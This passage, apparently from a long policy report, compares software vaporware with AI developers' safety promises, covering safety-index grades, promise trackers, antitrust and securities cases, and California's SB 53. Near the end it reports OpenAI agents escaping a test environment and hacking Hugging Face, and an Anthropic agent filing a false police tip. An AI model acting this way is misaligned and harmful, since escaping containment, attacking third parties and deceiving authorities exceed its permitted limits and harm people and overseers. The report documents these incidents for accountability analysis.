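| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
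| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The Institute gives OpenAI a C in its tables but a C+ in its text. The C seems right, because OpenAI's score is 0.02 below the 2.3 needed for a C+ and the Institute doesn't round up. Anthropic, for example, got a C+ with 2.66, although a B- starts at 2.7. OpenAI got a C+ in the winter edition, so its grade has fallen.

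That is a tiny margin. If five reviewers graded each domain and one of them raised OpenAI from C to C+ in one domain, OpenAI's overall score would rise by 0.3 ÷ 5 ÷ 6 = 0.01, so two such changes would restore the old grade. The 0.69 gap between Google DeepMind and Meta is much harder to explain by one or two reviewers' opinions.

The reviewers mostly judged how safe a company's practices looked, so a high grade doesn't mean that the company keeps its word. Anthropic, for example, ranked first five months after it dropped its general duty to pause. The Future of Life Institute reports that four companies without a safety framework got a little credit for having signed safety commitments. Two of them, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), had promised in Seoul to publish a framework and were 16 months late doing so.

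Mistral is also evidence that companies can easily ignore trackers. The Midas Project had named it in February 2025 as one of the companies that fell short. Meta's case is more hopeful. It rose from sixth to fourth in the Index and published a more detailed framework. But the Institute notes that companies were updating their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, so Meta may have been responding to the law. xAI fell from fourth to seventh and, for the first time since the first edition, didn't answer the survey.

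A twice-yearly index also goes out of date quickly. The summer edition came too early to include OpenAI's two-week pause in August or its decision in September to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, both of which might have improved the company's grade.

### What makes a promise trackable

To check a company's promise without its help, outsiders need a date or event by which the company must act, wording that doesn't change, and a result they can observe. AI developers' promises vary widely in how many of these they include.

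| Promise | Date or event | Fixed text | Observable result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seoul signatories: publish a safety framework | 10 February 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic: publish a risk report | Every three to six months | Yes, with a changelog | Yes |
| xAI: release no model that is dishonest more than half the time on the MASK test | Each release | Yes, though xAI claimed an unwritten exception | Yes, if someone publishes the score |
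| OpenAI: build a "true automated AI researcher" | March 2028 | Not without a definition | Only once OpenAI defines it |
| OpenAI: give 20 percent of its 2023 computing power to safety research | July 2027 | Yes | No |
| Meta (2025): protect its most dangerous models from theft as far as "commercially practicable" | None | Yes | No |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind: support an international pause | None | No agreed trigger | Yes, if a pause happened |

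Companies could fix many of these gaps fairly cheaply. OpenAI could publish how much computing power it gives to safety research each year. Meta could name a security standard and let an outside firm confirm that the company meets it.

A promise to pause is harder to track because no company will promise to stop alone. For such promises, AI Lab Watch suggested that a company commit to acting if it gets assurance that the other leading developers will too, and that it explain how it could get that assurance. Outsiders could then check whether the assurance was available and what the company did next. According to the Future of Life Institute, the calls for a pause in 2026 didn't define what would start it, what would end it or who would decide.

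Someone has to save copies of a promise to preserve its original wording, because a company can edit its own website. The Seoul promise is safe from this because it appears in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on a page with a dated log of changes. Open Terms Archive shows how companies' own documents could be tracked. Since November 2025, its volunteers have tracked 56 sets of terms from 11 generative AI services, using a computer that checks them twice a day. The project focuses on rules for using the products, but the same method would catch an unannounced edit to a safety framework.

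### A sample entry

A usable entry would record the original promise and everything needed to judge it later. The table fills one in for xAI's safety framework.

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Promise | Publish a safety framework, including the level of danger that would make xAI act |
| Source of the text | UK government page, 21 May 2024 |
| Deadline | 10 February 2025 |
| Conditions and exceptions | None |
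| What counts as keeping it | A public document with specific danger thresholds |
| Who can check | Anyone |
| What happened | Draft made up largely of placeholders in February 2025; fuller version in August 2025 |
| Later deadlines | In the draft, xAI promised a final version within three months |
| Slippage | Six months from the first deadline |
| What the company did in the meantime | Released Grok 4 in July 2025 |
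| Company's explanation | None found |
| Verdict | Late |

Whoever keeps the tracker should fill in "what counts as keeping it" before the deadline. Otherwise, once xAI had published its draft, a supporter could say that any document kept the promise, and a critic could demand a much better one than xAI had promised.

Besides "kept" and "broken", a tracker should also be able to mark a promise as "late", "withdrawn" (like Anthropic's duty to pause) or "unknown". "Unknown" would be the right verdict on OpenAI's promise of computing power until the company publishes figures or the deadline passes, and perhaps afterwards.

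### What reporters can check

Joe Mohen, the *Network World* writer who complained of an epidemic, blamed the press for printing vendors' claims without investigating them. If drug companies were as careless, he wrote, he could announce a cure for cancer "to a believing press". He estimated that 10 percent of software products didn't exist when their makers announced them, and thought vendors shouldn't announce a product to the press unless they were willing to prove it existed.

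Mohen's 10 percent was only a guess, but his rule was sensible. A demonstration isn't enough proof, though, because Ovation's fake one impressed reporters and helped put the program on a magazine cover. Reporters need to use the product themselves and choose what to type. They can check some claims just by counting. When Atari named 138 programs that developers were writing for its new ST computer, Time reported that only 44 were available.

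Microsoft's preannouncement of its operating system DOS 5 shows how the press can both help and worry a company. In 1990 Digital Research was competing with Microsoft with its own system, DR DOS 5. According to internal emails in The Register (1999), Microsoft told reporters that a major new release was coming that year, and the big American trade weeklies repeated this. But Paul Sherer of *PC Week* seemed to suspect that Microsoft was talking openly about DOS 5 to hurt its rival's sales. Chestnut, the Microsoft employee he interviewed, gave another reason and then wrote to colleagues, "I don't think he bought it."

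Chestnut feared that the article might make Microsoft look bad, so a sceptical reporter could make a company uncomfortable. But such scepticism probably could not have changed much, because Microsoft had also told nearly all the PC makers it supplied about DOS 5. Chestnut wrote in a self-evaluation that this had weakened Digital Research's chance of winning them over.

Reporters can test a released AI product much as they would have a spreadsheet. They can ask how a company made a demonstration, as Bloomberg did with Google's Gemini video. If a model isn't public, they have to rely on evaluators with access, and should ask who paid those evaluators and whether they were free to publish. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that almost no company obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind offered to pay outside testers. Payment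 doesn't make a result worthless, though, as Epoch AI's test of o3 showed.

Direct questions are useful even when reporters can't verify the answers. Within about a week of GPT-5.3-Codex's release, the Midas Project's complaint had reached the press, and OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws". Google answered the Midas Project's questions about Deep Think similarly. These answers didn't settle either dispute, but they put each company's interpretation on record, which makes it harder for them to offer a different one next time.

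Reporters can't see a company's internal tests, or learn that it skipped one, unless someone tells them. OpenAI disclosed in its survey response that outside safety testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use", which a reporter could not have discovered by trying the finished product. No other company explained how its outside testing related to its own use of a model.

Computing budgets are just as well hidden, and the Superalignment team's shortage became public only through a leak. Such leaks tend to come after the damage is done, and reporters can seldom check them against the company's records. They also depend on staff feeling safe to talk. By June 2026, only two of the nine companies in the Index, Anthropic and OpenAI, had published a whistleblowing policy, and reviewers criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

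An auditor with access to a company's records could check claims that reporters can't. Miles Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI, launched a nonprofit called the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to promote outside audits and develop standards for them, according to Fortune (2026). Reporters would still need to ask how much the auditors saw and who chose them.

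### Objections to trackers

Trackers depend on what companies disclose, so they can end up penalising companies for being open. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are true. It also has trouble telling a company with poor safety practices from one that just discloses little about its practices. Reviewers could criticise specifics of OpenAI's outside testing because the company was open about it, while its rivals disclosed nothing on the subject.

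One remedy is to report how many promises outsiders could check alongside how many the company kept. Suppose two developers each make ten promises. Outsiders can check eight of the first developer's and find that it kept six. They can check only two of the second's and find that it kept both. The second developer has the higher rate on checked promises, 100 percent against 75, even though outsiders confirmed four fewer kept promises. Publishing both figures would reduce what a company gains from secrecy, without accusing it of breaking promises nobody could check.

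Trackers may also encourage companies to write vague promises. Critics could report a clear violation of xAI's numerical limit on dishonesty, but nobody can catch a company breaking a promise about procedures it "may utilize". A tracker can discourage this by grading wording separately from conduct, so that a company with vague rules gets a poor grade for wording even if it has no recorded violations. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) take roughly this approach in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scoring 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria to assess what each commits its company to do.

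Promise trackers may find it harder to avoid punishing caution. OpenAI said in its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* that it was treating the model as highly capable at hacking without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. If OpenAI had waited for proof, its stricter rules wouldn't have applied and the Midas Project would have had no violation to allege. A fair entry would mention both OpenAI's cautious classification and the safeguards it allegedly left out. Omitting the classification could encourage other developers to wait for proof before applying stricter rules.

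The people who run trackers often want particular policies. The Midas Project describes its method as "public advocacy", and its first major campaign pressed Cognition, a maker of AI coding agents, to publish a safety policy. The Future of Life Institute began a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in February 2026. Cumming (2025) announced the previous edition's grades in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, which quoted the Institute's president complaining that American AI companies were "less regulated than restaurants".

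This probably affects the Index a little. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement that nobody should build superintelligence until people can control it and the public is in favour. The Institute lists that statement among its own projects. Another indicator is whether the company answered the Institute's survey. A developer could therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the Institute or not answering its survey, neither of which makes its models more dangerous. One of the seven reviewers also runs Encode, a policy group, and Encode's Nathan Calvin publicly rejected OpenAI's reading of its own framework.

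Advocates can still keep accurate records, and they have a reason to do this work, which few others have taken on. The Institute publishes the evidence it gave its reviewers, so a sceptic can drop the two doubtful indicators and grade the companies again. But it keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether reviewers with stronger policy views marked more harshly. Publishing the grades without names would help. A neutral archive could also save the promises and deadlines, so that advocates and companies argue over the verdicts from the same text.

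## Antitrust law and false announcements

Trackers and reporters work mostly from what companies choose to publish, but in a lawsuit, a court can order a company to hand over internal records. The Microsoft emails about DOS 5 came out this way in an antitrust case. Antitrust law protects competition, so it covers a false announcement only if the announcement helps a powerful company gain or keep control of a market.

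### What a plaintiff has to show

The main American law against monopolies is Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which Congress passed in 1890. Having a monopoly is legal, but a company breaks the law if it gains or keeps one by shutting competitors out rather than through a better product, better managers or good luck. Trying to gain a monopoly is also illegal if the company specifically intended to monopolise the market and was dangerously likely to succeed. Both the government and competitors can sue, and competitors can recover three times their losses.

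In its 1995 memorandum on vaporware, the Department of Justice explained that a preannouncement is illegal only if the company knew it was false and the announcement helped the company gain, keep or use market power. A plaintiff therefore has to prove market power, knowledge of the falsehood and harm to competition.

The Department's main reason for protecting honest mistakes was that buyers need information about future products. The ordinary law of fraud supplies another reason, which Stucke (2010) explains in *How Do (and Should) Competition Authorities Treat a Dominant Firm's Deception*. People who break a promise have lied only if they didn't intend to keep it when they made it, and the broken promise alone doesn't prove that. If it did, a court could treat any breach of contract as fraud.

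The judge in the Microsoft case asked whether a true announcement could be illegal if the company's secret aim was to defeat a competitor. The Department found little support for this in earlier cases. Companies that compete hard always want to take sales from rivals, usually by offering better products or lower prices, which the law is meant to encourage.

According to Choi and colleagues, the economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed that even a true announcement can hurt people in a market with network effects. Buyers who wait for the new technology may be better off, but people who already own the old one lose the benefit of new users joining them, and later buyers may have preferred the old one too. This harm has no remedy, because a court could prevent it only by punishing a company for telling the truth.

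It is less clear how the law should treat a company that believes its announced date but has no good reason to. The Department quoted a leading antitrust treatise that would protect an announcement only if the company sincerely and reasonably believed it. Robert Prentice, the law professor who wrote about vaporware with John Langmore, similarly proposed holding a monopolist liable if it had no reasonable basis for its announcement or knew of specific facts that contradicted it. Under either rule, managers couldn't protect themselves by not asking their engineers whether a date was possible.

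### IBM, Memorex and Kodak

In the 1960s Control Data Corporation sold a computer that was faster than anything IBM made. IBM responded by announcing the System/360 Model 91, and Control Data's sales fell significantly. IBM didn't release the Model 91 for another two years. The Justice Department accused IBM of doing this deliberately in its 1969 antitrust suit.

No court ruled on the accusation. The government dropped the case in 1982, and an appeals court stopped the trial judge from reviewing that decision. Control Data had also sued IBM but settled in 1973.

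IBM avoided preannouncing products while the case lasted, apparently because of it. In January 1982 the magazine *BYTE* noted with approval that IBM wouldn't discuss anything dealers couldn't sell the next day. The government dropped the case that same month. In November 1983 IBM announced its PCjr home computer four months before people could generally buy it, probably to hurt its rivals' Christmas sales. This is fairly good evidence that antitrust law can discourage early announcements, but it took a 13-year lawsuit. IBM's caution presumably also deprived customers of some honest notice of coming products.

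Memorex, which sold disk drives and other equipment for IBM computers, also complained about an early IBM product announcement. A federal court in California rejected the claim in 1978 because it found "nothing knowingly false" in the announcement, and an appeals court upheld the decision. In 1983 another appeals court applied the same standard to AT&T, after its competitor MCI objected to AT&T's early announcement of new prices. A Missouri court had gone further in 1953, when it found no antitrust violation even though a company never released a product it had announced.

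Berkey Photo, a competitor of Kodak, had nearly the opposite complaint. It argued that Kodak should have told other camera makers about its small 110 camera before introducing it in 1972, so that they could prepare. In 1979 an appeals court ruled that Kodak had no such duty. A monopolist can therefore keep a new product secret or announce it early, as long as it doesn't lie.

In a footnote about misleading advertising, the same court also made it harder to sue over false statements to buyers. It wrote that a competitor would first have to overcome a presumption that the statements had hardly affected competition. In 1995 the Department of Justice knew of no case in which a court had found that a false preannouncement affected a market enough to break the law.

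Stucke objects to this presumption. Under the Lanham Act, the American law on false advertising, courts increasingly presume that a company caused harm if it deliberately misled people in an advertisement comparing its product with a rival's. Under the Sherman Act, the victim of a monopolist's lie may have to prove the harm, even though a monopolist can probably do more damage.

Some evidence also suggests that announcements can affect a whole market. David Dranove and Neil Gandal studied the retailer Circuit City's early announcement of DIVX, a rival to the DVD, and found that it slowed the spread of DVD players. They suggest that an announcement by an established company would have a larger effect. But Circuit City did release DIVX, so they measured the effect of an early announcement rather than a false one, which might work differently if buyers were suspicious of it.

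### The Microsoft settlement

In 1994 the Justice Department accused Microsoft of using unfair licences to keep computer makers from choosing other operating systems, and the two sides settled. Under the Tunney Act, a judge had to decide whether the settlement was in the public interest. The judge, Stanley Sporkin, wanted to know why the government had done nothing about vaporware.

The Department replied that it had lacked the evidence for such a charge when it filed the case but could still bring one later. In February 1995 Sporkin refused to approve the settlement, partly because this answer didn't satisfy him. He called vaporware "deceitful on its face" and thought the government was using a standard suited to criminal cases. Microsoft called the vaporware charges "entirely false".

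Sporkin defined vaporware as announcing a product before it is ready for the sole purpose of stopping people from buying a competitor's. By this definition, a company could be guilty even if it gave the right release date. But a "sole purpose" would be very difficult to prove, because almost any early announcement helps some customers plan. Stucke shares Sporkin's frustration with the government, but thinks the government's standard matched the ordinary law of fraud.

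That June, an appeals court reversed Sporkin's decision and sent the case to another judge with instructions to approve the settlement. It held that Sporkin had exceeded his powers under the Tunney Act. The government had never charged Microsoft with vaporware, so the court didn't decide whether Microsoft had engaged in the practice or whether it was illegal.

### Caldera's case over DOS 5

The software company Caldera came much closer to getting an answer. In 1996 it bought the rights to DR DOS, the operating system that Digital Research had sold in competition with Microsoft's, and sued Microsoft, alleging that it had driven DR DOS out of the market. *Caldera, Inc. v Microsoft Corp* (Benson, 1999), one of the judge's opinions in the case, gives Caldera's account of what happened.

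On 26 April 1990, Digital Research announced that DR DOS 5.0 would be available in eight weeks. Microsoft immediately told the trade press that it was developing MS-DOS 5.0, in what its product manager, Mark Chestnut, called an "aggressive leak" campaign. Chestnut also visited dozens of computer makers in several countries and told them to expect MS-DOS 5.0 by September, but it reached the market nine months later than he had said. Caldera said his visits had led computer makers to put off switching to DR DOS.

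For the purposes of these motions, Microsoft didn't dispute that it had a monopoly, so the parties argued about what it knew and whether it caused harm. Caldera's expert said the September date was impossible to meet because it left only three months for outside users to test the software. Caldera also relied on internal Microsoft documents that mentioned motivating people to achieve "fake" ship dates and lying to the team about schedules. Microsoft (1999) answered that Caldera still had no evidence for its claims after nearly three years of investigation.

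The documents are damaging but don't quite prove that Microsoft lied to its customers. Managers sometimes give programmers an unrealistic deadline to make them work faster, and the sales staff may then repeat it in good faith. After a difficult interview about DOS 5, Chestnut wrote that he had felt like Richard Nixon insisting he wasn't a crook. He may have had something to hide, or the reporter may just have been hostile.

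In June 1999 Judge Dee Benson refused to dismiss the claim about the announcement before trial. Stucke reports that Benson recognised how hard it is to prove what someone was thinking, and considered whether a date was reasonable relevant to whether the company knew it was false. This is a sensible compromise, because a company isn't liable merely for being careless but can't expect a jury to believe that it sincerely held an absurd opinion.

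Microsoft settled Caldera's case in January 2000, before it reached a jury, and paid about $275 million without admitting wrongdoing, according to Directions on Microsoft's *Caldera Lawsuit Settled* (2000). Directions on Microsoft considered the case weaker in many respects than the government's later suit against Microsoft, but noted that a trial would have exposed some questionable business tactics. Microsoft may therefore have paid partly to avoid bad publicity.

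The payment also covered much more than the September date. Caldera accused Microsoft of spreading false fears that DR DOS wouldn't work with Windows, and of using a licence that charged computer makers for MS-DOS on every machine they shipped, even those without it. Caldera called this licence Microsoft's most effective single weapon. If so, DR DOS might have failed even if Chestnut had given an accurate date.

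The $275 million came in January 2000, more than nine years after the announcement. At 10 percent annual interest, it was equivalent to only about $110 million in September 1990. By then Digital Research no longer existed as an independent company, and Microsoft still dominated the market. Franklin Fisher argued that customers wouldn't let a company get away with lying repeatedly, but Stucke replies that a monopolist may prefer "a tarnished reputation" to a competitor, and may need to lie only occasionally.

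Stucke found that few plaintiffs had brought antitrust claims over vaporware by 2010, and even fewer had got as far as Caldera. The Federal Trade Commission had more success through settlements. Its 1975 settlement with Xerox addressed the company's practice of responding to rivals' new models by announcing copiers and taking orders for them before they were available. Its 2010 settlement with Intel prohibited the company from deceiving people about its road maps, or plans for future chips. Settlements like these are easier to get than judgments because the regulator doesn't have to prove in court what anyone at the company knew.

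### Whether antitrust should be involved

Stephan Levy and Alannah Orrison discussed antitrust law and false announcements in *The Antitrust Bulletin* in 1997. Levy advised against changing the law, although his model, in which a firm can profit by giving customers a false upgrade date, seems to support punishing such firms. *Vaporware*, his 1996 working paper, showed that an intentional lie could take sales from a rival and increase the liar's market power, which are the things a plaintiff has to prove. But his model left out honest mistakes, and he thought courts would find it very hard to tell them from lies.

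A lie doesn't always hurt the rival, even in Levy's model. Suppose 100 new customers arrive at each date, and firm A's upgrade is due at date 4. If everyone knew this, firm B would sell to 50 customers at date 1, 50 at date 2 and none after that. Now suppose A announces the upgrade for date 3 and 55 percent of customers believe it. B still sells to 50 customers at date 1 and to the 45 who don't believe A at date 2. At date 3, A gives the true date, but only 80 percent believe it, so B sells to another 20. B ends up with 115 customers instead of 100 because A's lie has made some people doubt the truth. This is a good reason to require proof of harm as well as proof of a lie.

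Orrison agreed with Levy that antitrust law should ignore honest mistakes, but she read him as concluding that companies won't produce vaporware at all, which would leave nothing for antitrust law to address. In Levy's working paper, however, firms with good reputations do lie. He may have changed his argument before publication, or Orrison may have been thinking of the case where customers are too sceptical for lying to be profitable.

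Levy's cautious position fits the history better. Intentional vaporware probably happens, so the law should cover it. But courts have had so much trouble identifying it that a stricter rule would mostly scare honest companies out of preannouncing products. That could hurt customers, who gain from preannouncements in Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm's model in *Vaporware*, even though some are lies.

### The same test applied to AI

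A plaintiff suing an AI developer would have trouble proving market power. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete closely, and customers can download capable models from smaller companies. Google may be the easiest target, since a federal judge ruled in 2024 that it had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. But a plaintiff would still have to show that a false announcement about Gemini helped Google keep that monopoly or made the company dangerously likely to gain another.

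If a developer missed an announced release date, proving that it knew the date was false would be no easier than it was for DOS 5. Elon Musk, for example, may well have believed that Grok 5 would be out by the end of 2025. A plaintiff would have a better chance if the announcement was about what a model can already do, because that is a present fact, and a company that invented a test score couldn't say that the engineering was harder than expected.

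Announcing a false release date for a model could divert customers from a rival, much as Chestnut's visits may have done. Someone using a chatbot at home can switch in minutes and has little reason to wait. But a bank choosing an AI supplier for the next three years might wait several months for a better model, and the rival could lose the whole contract. The damage would be largest if the bank's staff and other software then came to depend on the model the bank had waited for.

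False safety commitments fit the test much less well. If a developer promises to check whether its model helps people make biological weapons and then doesn't, the main victims would be the public, and Section 2 isn't designed to protect them from accidents or attacks. A rival that paid for real tests might still have a claim. For example, two developers might bid for a hospital chain's business, both promising independent testing for dangerous medical advice. One spends $20 million on the tests, while the other skips them and wins with a lower price.

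The closest precedent is a dispute between Broadcom and Qualcomm over mobile phone technology. Companies that set a common technical standard often ask patent owners to promise in advance to license their technology on fair terms. Broadcom accused Qualcomm of making this promise falsely to get its technology into the standard, and then breaking it. In 2007 an appeals court ruled that this could violate antitrust law if the promise was intentionally false and the standards body had relied on it. The honest bidder could similarly argue that the hospital chain relied on a false promise of testing.

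But in a 2008 case about the chip designer Rambus, another appeals court was stricter and required proof that the standards body would have chosen differently if it had known the truth. Under that rule, the honest bidder would have to show that the hospital chain would have turned down the cheaper offer if it had known the truth. The bidder would also have to show harm to competition in the whole market, and losing one contract to a small company that lied wouldn't be enough. An AI contract rarely gives one company control over an entire industry, as a standard can.

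Stucke describes a wider danger, in which buyers can't tell honest sellers from dishonest ones and the dishonest ones drive the others out. In the 1960s and 1970s, Robert Steiner, a former president of the toy company Kenner, feared that his commercials wouldn't sell toys unless they matched his competitors' exaggerations. AI developers could face the same pressure to make safety promises they don't intend to keep. Section 2 is poorly suited to this problem because it deals with companies that have or nearly have a monopoly, and a whole industry can make false promises without any one company dominating it.

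A rival would also need some evidence before it could search a developer's records. Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required antitrust plaintiffs to include facts in their complaint that make their claim plausible. Caldera could start from a publicly missed release date. A company that suspects a competitor of skipping a safety test may have no such facts unless one of the competitor's employees talks.

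### Agreements to slow down

Antitrust law can also hinder safety commitments that developers sincerely want to make. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably. If the leading developers agreed to withhold their next models until safeguards improved, they would be agreeing to limit what they sell, which is a classic way for companies to keep prices high.

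Developers who agreed to pause together would probably argue that competition was making them careless. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 1978 from the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from competing on price for work because it said cheap engineering might endanger the public. The Court held that a group of competitors can't defend such a ban by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. The ruling is a problem for developers because the usual case for a joint pause is that none of them can risk being careful while the others race ahead.

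A pause differs from a ban on competitive bidding, and a court might view it more favorably if it was short and covered one specific danger. Shared safety standards carry even less legal risk. In 1994 the Federal Trade Commission told the American Medical Association that antitrust law doesn't stop competitors from regulating themselves to protect consumers from fraud and similar abuses. Developers could ask for similar advice before they signed an agreement.

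Companies can also abuse standards to shut out competitors. In the 1980s, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring packed a meeting of the National Fire Protection Association with their own supporters, who voted to keep plastic pipes out of its safety code. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that antitrust law applied to this conduct, but it approved of safety standards based on objective expert judgement, with procedures to guard against members who want to stifle competition. Large AI developers might be tempted to write a standard that companies giving away their models couldn't meet. Including independent experts and smaller competitors would reduce both that temptation and the legal risk.

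The antitrust risk also depends on the form of the promise. A developer that announces it will pause if its own model fails a test has not agreed to anything with its competitors. AI Lab Watch suggests that a company promise to pause if it gets assurance that the others will too, which is riskier because the assurances could amount to an agreement. The developers could avoid that risk by sending their assurances to a government that then imposed the pause by law.

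Informal government approval might not protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In 1940 the Supreme Court refused to excuse oil companies that had propped up prices, even though they argued that federal officials knew about it and had encouraged them. The White House accord of September 2026 seems fairly safe because hiring an auditor doesn't limit what a company sells. An agreement to delay models would be legally safer if Congress exempted it.

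Any exemption would have to be narrow, because competitors can also cooperate to avoid spending money on safety. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the major American carmakers of using a joint research programme to delay pollution controls, by agreeing that none of them would get ahead. The carmakers settled without a trial. Under a broad exemption, AI developers could similarly agree to do only as much testing as the least willing of them would pay for.

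## Consumer, securities and AI safety law

A rival that sues over a false announcement under antitrust law has to prove harm to competition in a whole market. Customers and investors mainly have to show that a company misled them about something they paid for, which is easier. Laws against deception therefore worked against companies when antitrust law would not have, and American states are now using them against AI developers. California has also passed a law that requires large developers to follow their own safety rules.

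### The Lisa's disk drive and Dell's missing software

In November 1982, shortly before launching the Lisa computer, Apple announced that it had developed and extensively tested a new disk drive, nicknamed Twiggy, for the machine. But internal tests had found the drive slow and unreliable. The Lisa sold badly, Apple's share price collapsed in 1983, and investors sued.

In 1989 an appeals court let the investors go to trial only over Apple's statements about the Twiggy disk drive. Apple had also been much too optimistic about Lisa sales, but the press had reported the risks so widely that the court didn't think Apple's optimism had misled the market. Outsiders had no such warning about the drive. In 1991 a jury found two Apple executives liable for damages of about $100 million. The judge threw out the verdict, and the case settled for $16 million.

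The Lisa shipped with the drive in it, so this wasn't vaporware in the broad sense. But the case is a closer precedent for AI safety than the fight over DOS 5, because it concerned what a company said about its own tests. Journalists could challenge a sales forecast, but only Apple knew how the drive had performed in its laboratory.

Apple paid more than twice the $7.2 million average for securities settlements from 1989 to 1994. The investors had to show that they had lost money on their shares, which limits this kind of suit to announcements that affect the share price. They didn't have to show that Apple had a monopoly or that a competitor had suffered.

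Dell's case was closer to ordinary vaporware. Dell advertised computers that came with a set of programs, but some of the programs weren't available yet, so it shipped the computers with a coupon for them. In 1998 the Federal Trade Commission accused Dell of breaking a rule for companies that sell by mail or telephone. Under that rule, a seller needs a reasonable basis for expecting to ship on time. If it can't ship on time, it must tell customers and let them cancel for a refund. Dell paid $800,000 to settle.

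The Commission didn't need to show that Dell had lied, because even an honest seller breaks the rule if it keeps a customer's money without offering the choice to cancel. This avoids the question of intent that caused trouble in the Microsoft cases, and a similar rule would have suited the buyers in the Siri settlement. But the Commission can usually fine a company for a first offence only if it has broken a specific rule, and no such rule covers a safety test that a developer promised and skipped.

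### "AI washing" and share offerings

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets, calls false or exaggerated claims about AI "AI washing". In March 2024 it settled its first two such cases. According to the SEC, the investment adviser Delphia had said it fed clients' data into an AI system that helped choose investments, when it had no such system. The SEC also found that Global Predictions had falsely called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings.

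In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, which sold a voice assistant for drive-through restaurants. Presto had said the product removed the need for people to take orders, but according to the SEC, most orders still needed human help. Three months later the SEC and federal prosecutors accused the founder of Nate, a shopping app, of raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases. They alleged that contractors completed the purchases by hand. If so, the case resembles Ovation's faked demonstration, except that Nate had a working service.

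All four cases concern what a company said its technology was already doing, so investigators could compare each claim with the system as it was at the time. The companies were also small. The cases show that the SEC will act on plain falsehoods, but not how it would treat a leading developer's claim that its safeguards are adequate.

Selling shares to the public adds considerably to a developer's liability. Investors who sue for ordinary securities fraud must show that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about it. But a company must also file a registration statement before a public offering, and under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can sue over an important false statement in it without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can be liable too, unless they investigated with reasonable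 care.

In 1995, Congress protected many honest forecasts, provided that companies label them as forecasts and give meaningful warnings, but this protection doesn't cover initial public offerings. A developer therefore takes a greater risk by putting a hopeful statement about future safeguards in its registration statement than by putting the same words in a blog post a year earlier.

In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four advocacy groups cite the amended registration statement that Anthropic filed on 10 November 2026. They say Anthropic warned in it that an AI catastrophe could do more harm than the whole insurance industry could underwrite. Such a warning protects a company, because investors can't easily complain later that it hid the danger.

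A warning can mislead if it describes something as a possibility after it has already happened. In 2021 an appeals court let investors sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, on this ground. Alphabet had told investors that its risks hadn't materially changed, although Google had already discovered a flaw that exposed the data of its social network's users. A developer that warned its models "could" escape from a test environment, when some already had, might face the same argument.

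Securities law is still an awkward way to enforce safety commitments, because it compensates investors. If a developer skips a promised test and nothing goes wrong, it saves its shareholders money. If the untested model injures members of the public, shareholders can sue over the fall in the share price, but the people injured need a claim under some other law.

### California's SB 53

California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. It applies most fully to companies that train the most powerful models and have yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. Only the attorney general can sue, and can seek up to $1 million per violation.

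The companies decide what goes into their frameworks. In *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, as saying it was "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". A company may also change its rules, but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any important change. It could therefore legally revise a condition in the same week a model meets it, but not without disclosing the revision.

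SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks and about whether a company is following its framework. A statement is exempt if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The ban resembles Robert Prentice's proposed rule for monopolists' product announcements, but it requires neither a monopoly nor proof that a competitor lost sales.

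The law also requires developers to report some serious incidents to the state, but defines them narrowly. As passed, it covers loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is injured. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, Politico reported that the hack fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules. OpenAI disclosed it anyway.

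In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor them for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That would probably cover the Hugging Face hack, but probably not an agent that submits a false tip to the police, as one of Anthropic's did in Philadelphia, since nobody's confidential information is at stake. OpenAI had opposed the law before it passed, so the request is a real change of position, though a company can benefit from helping to define the incidents it must look for.

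### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which it uses to comply with SB 53. In it, OpenAI said it would assess each new model for four dangers: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each danger, it would place the model in one of three risk tiers, which would determine the safeguards the model needed.

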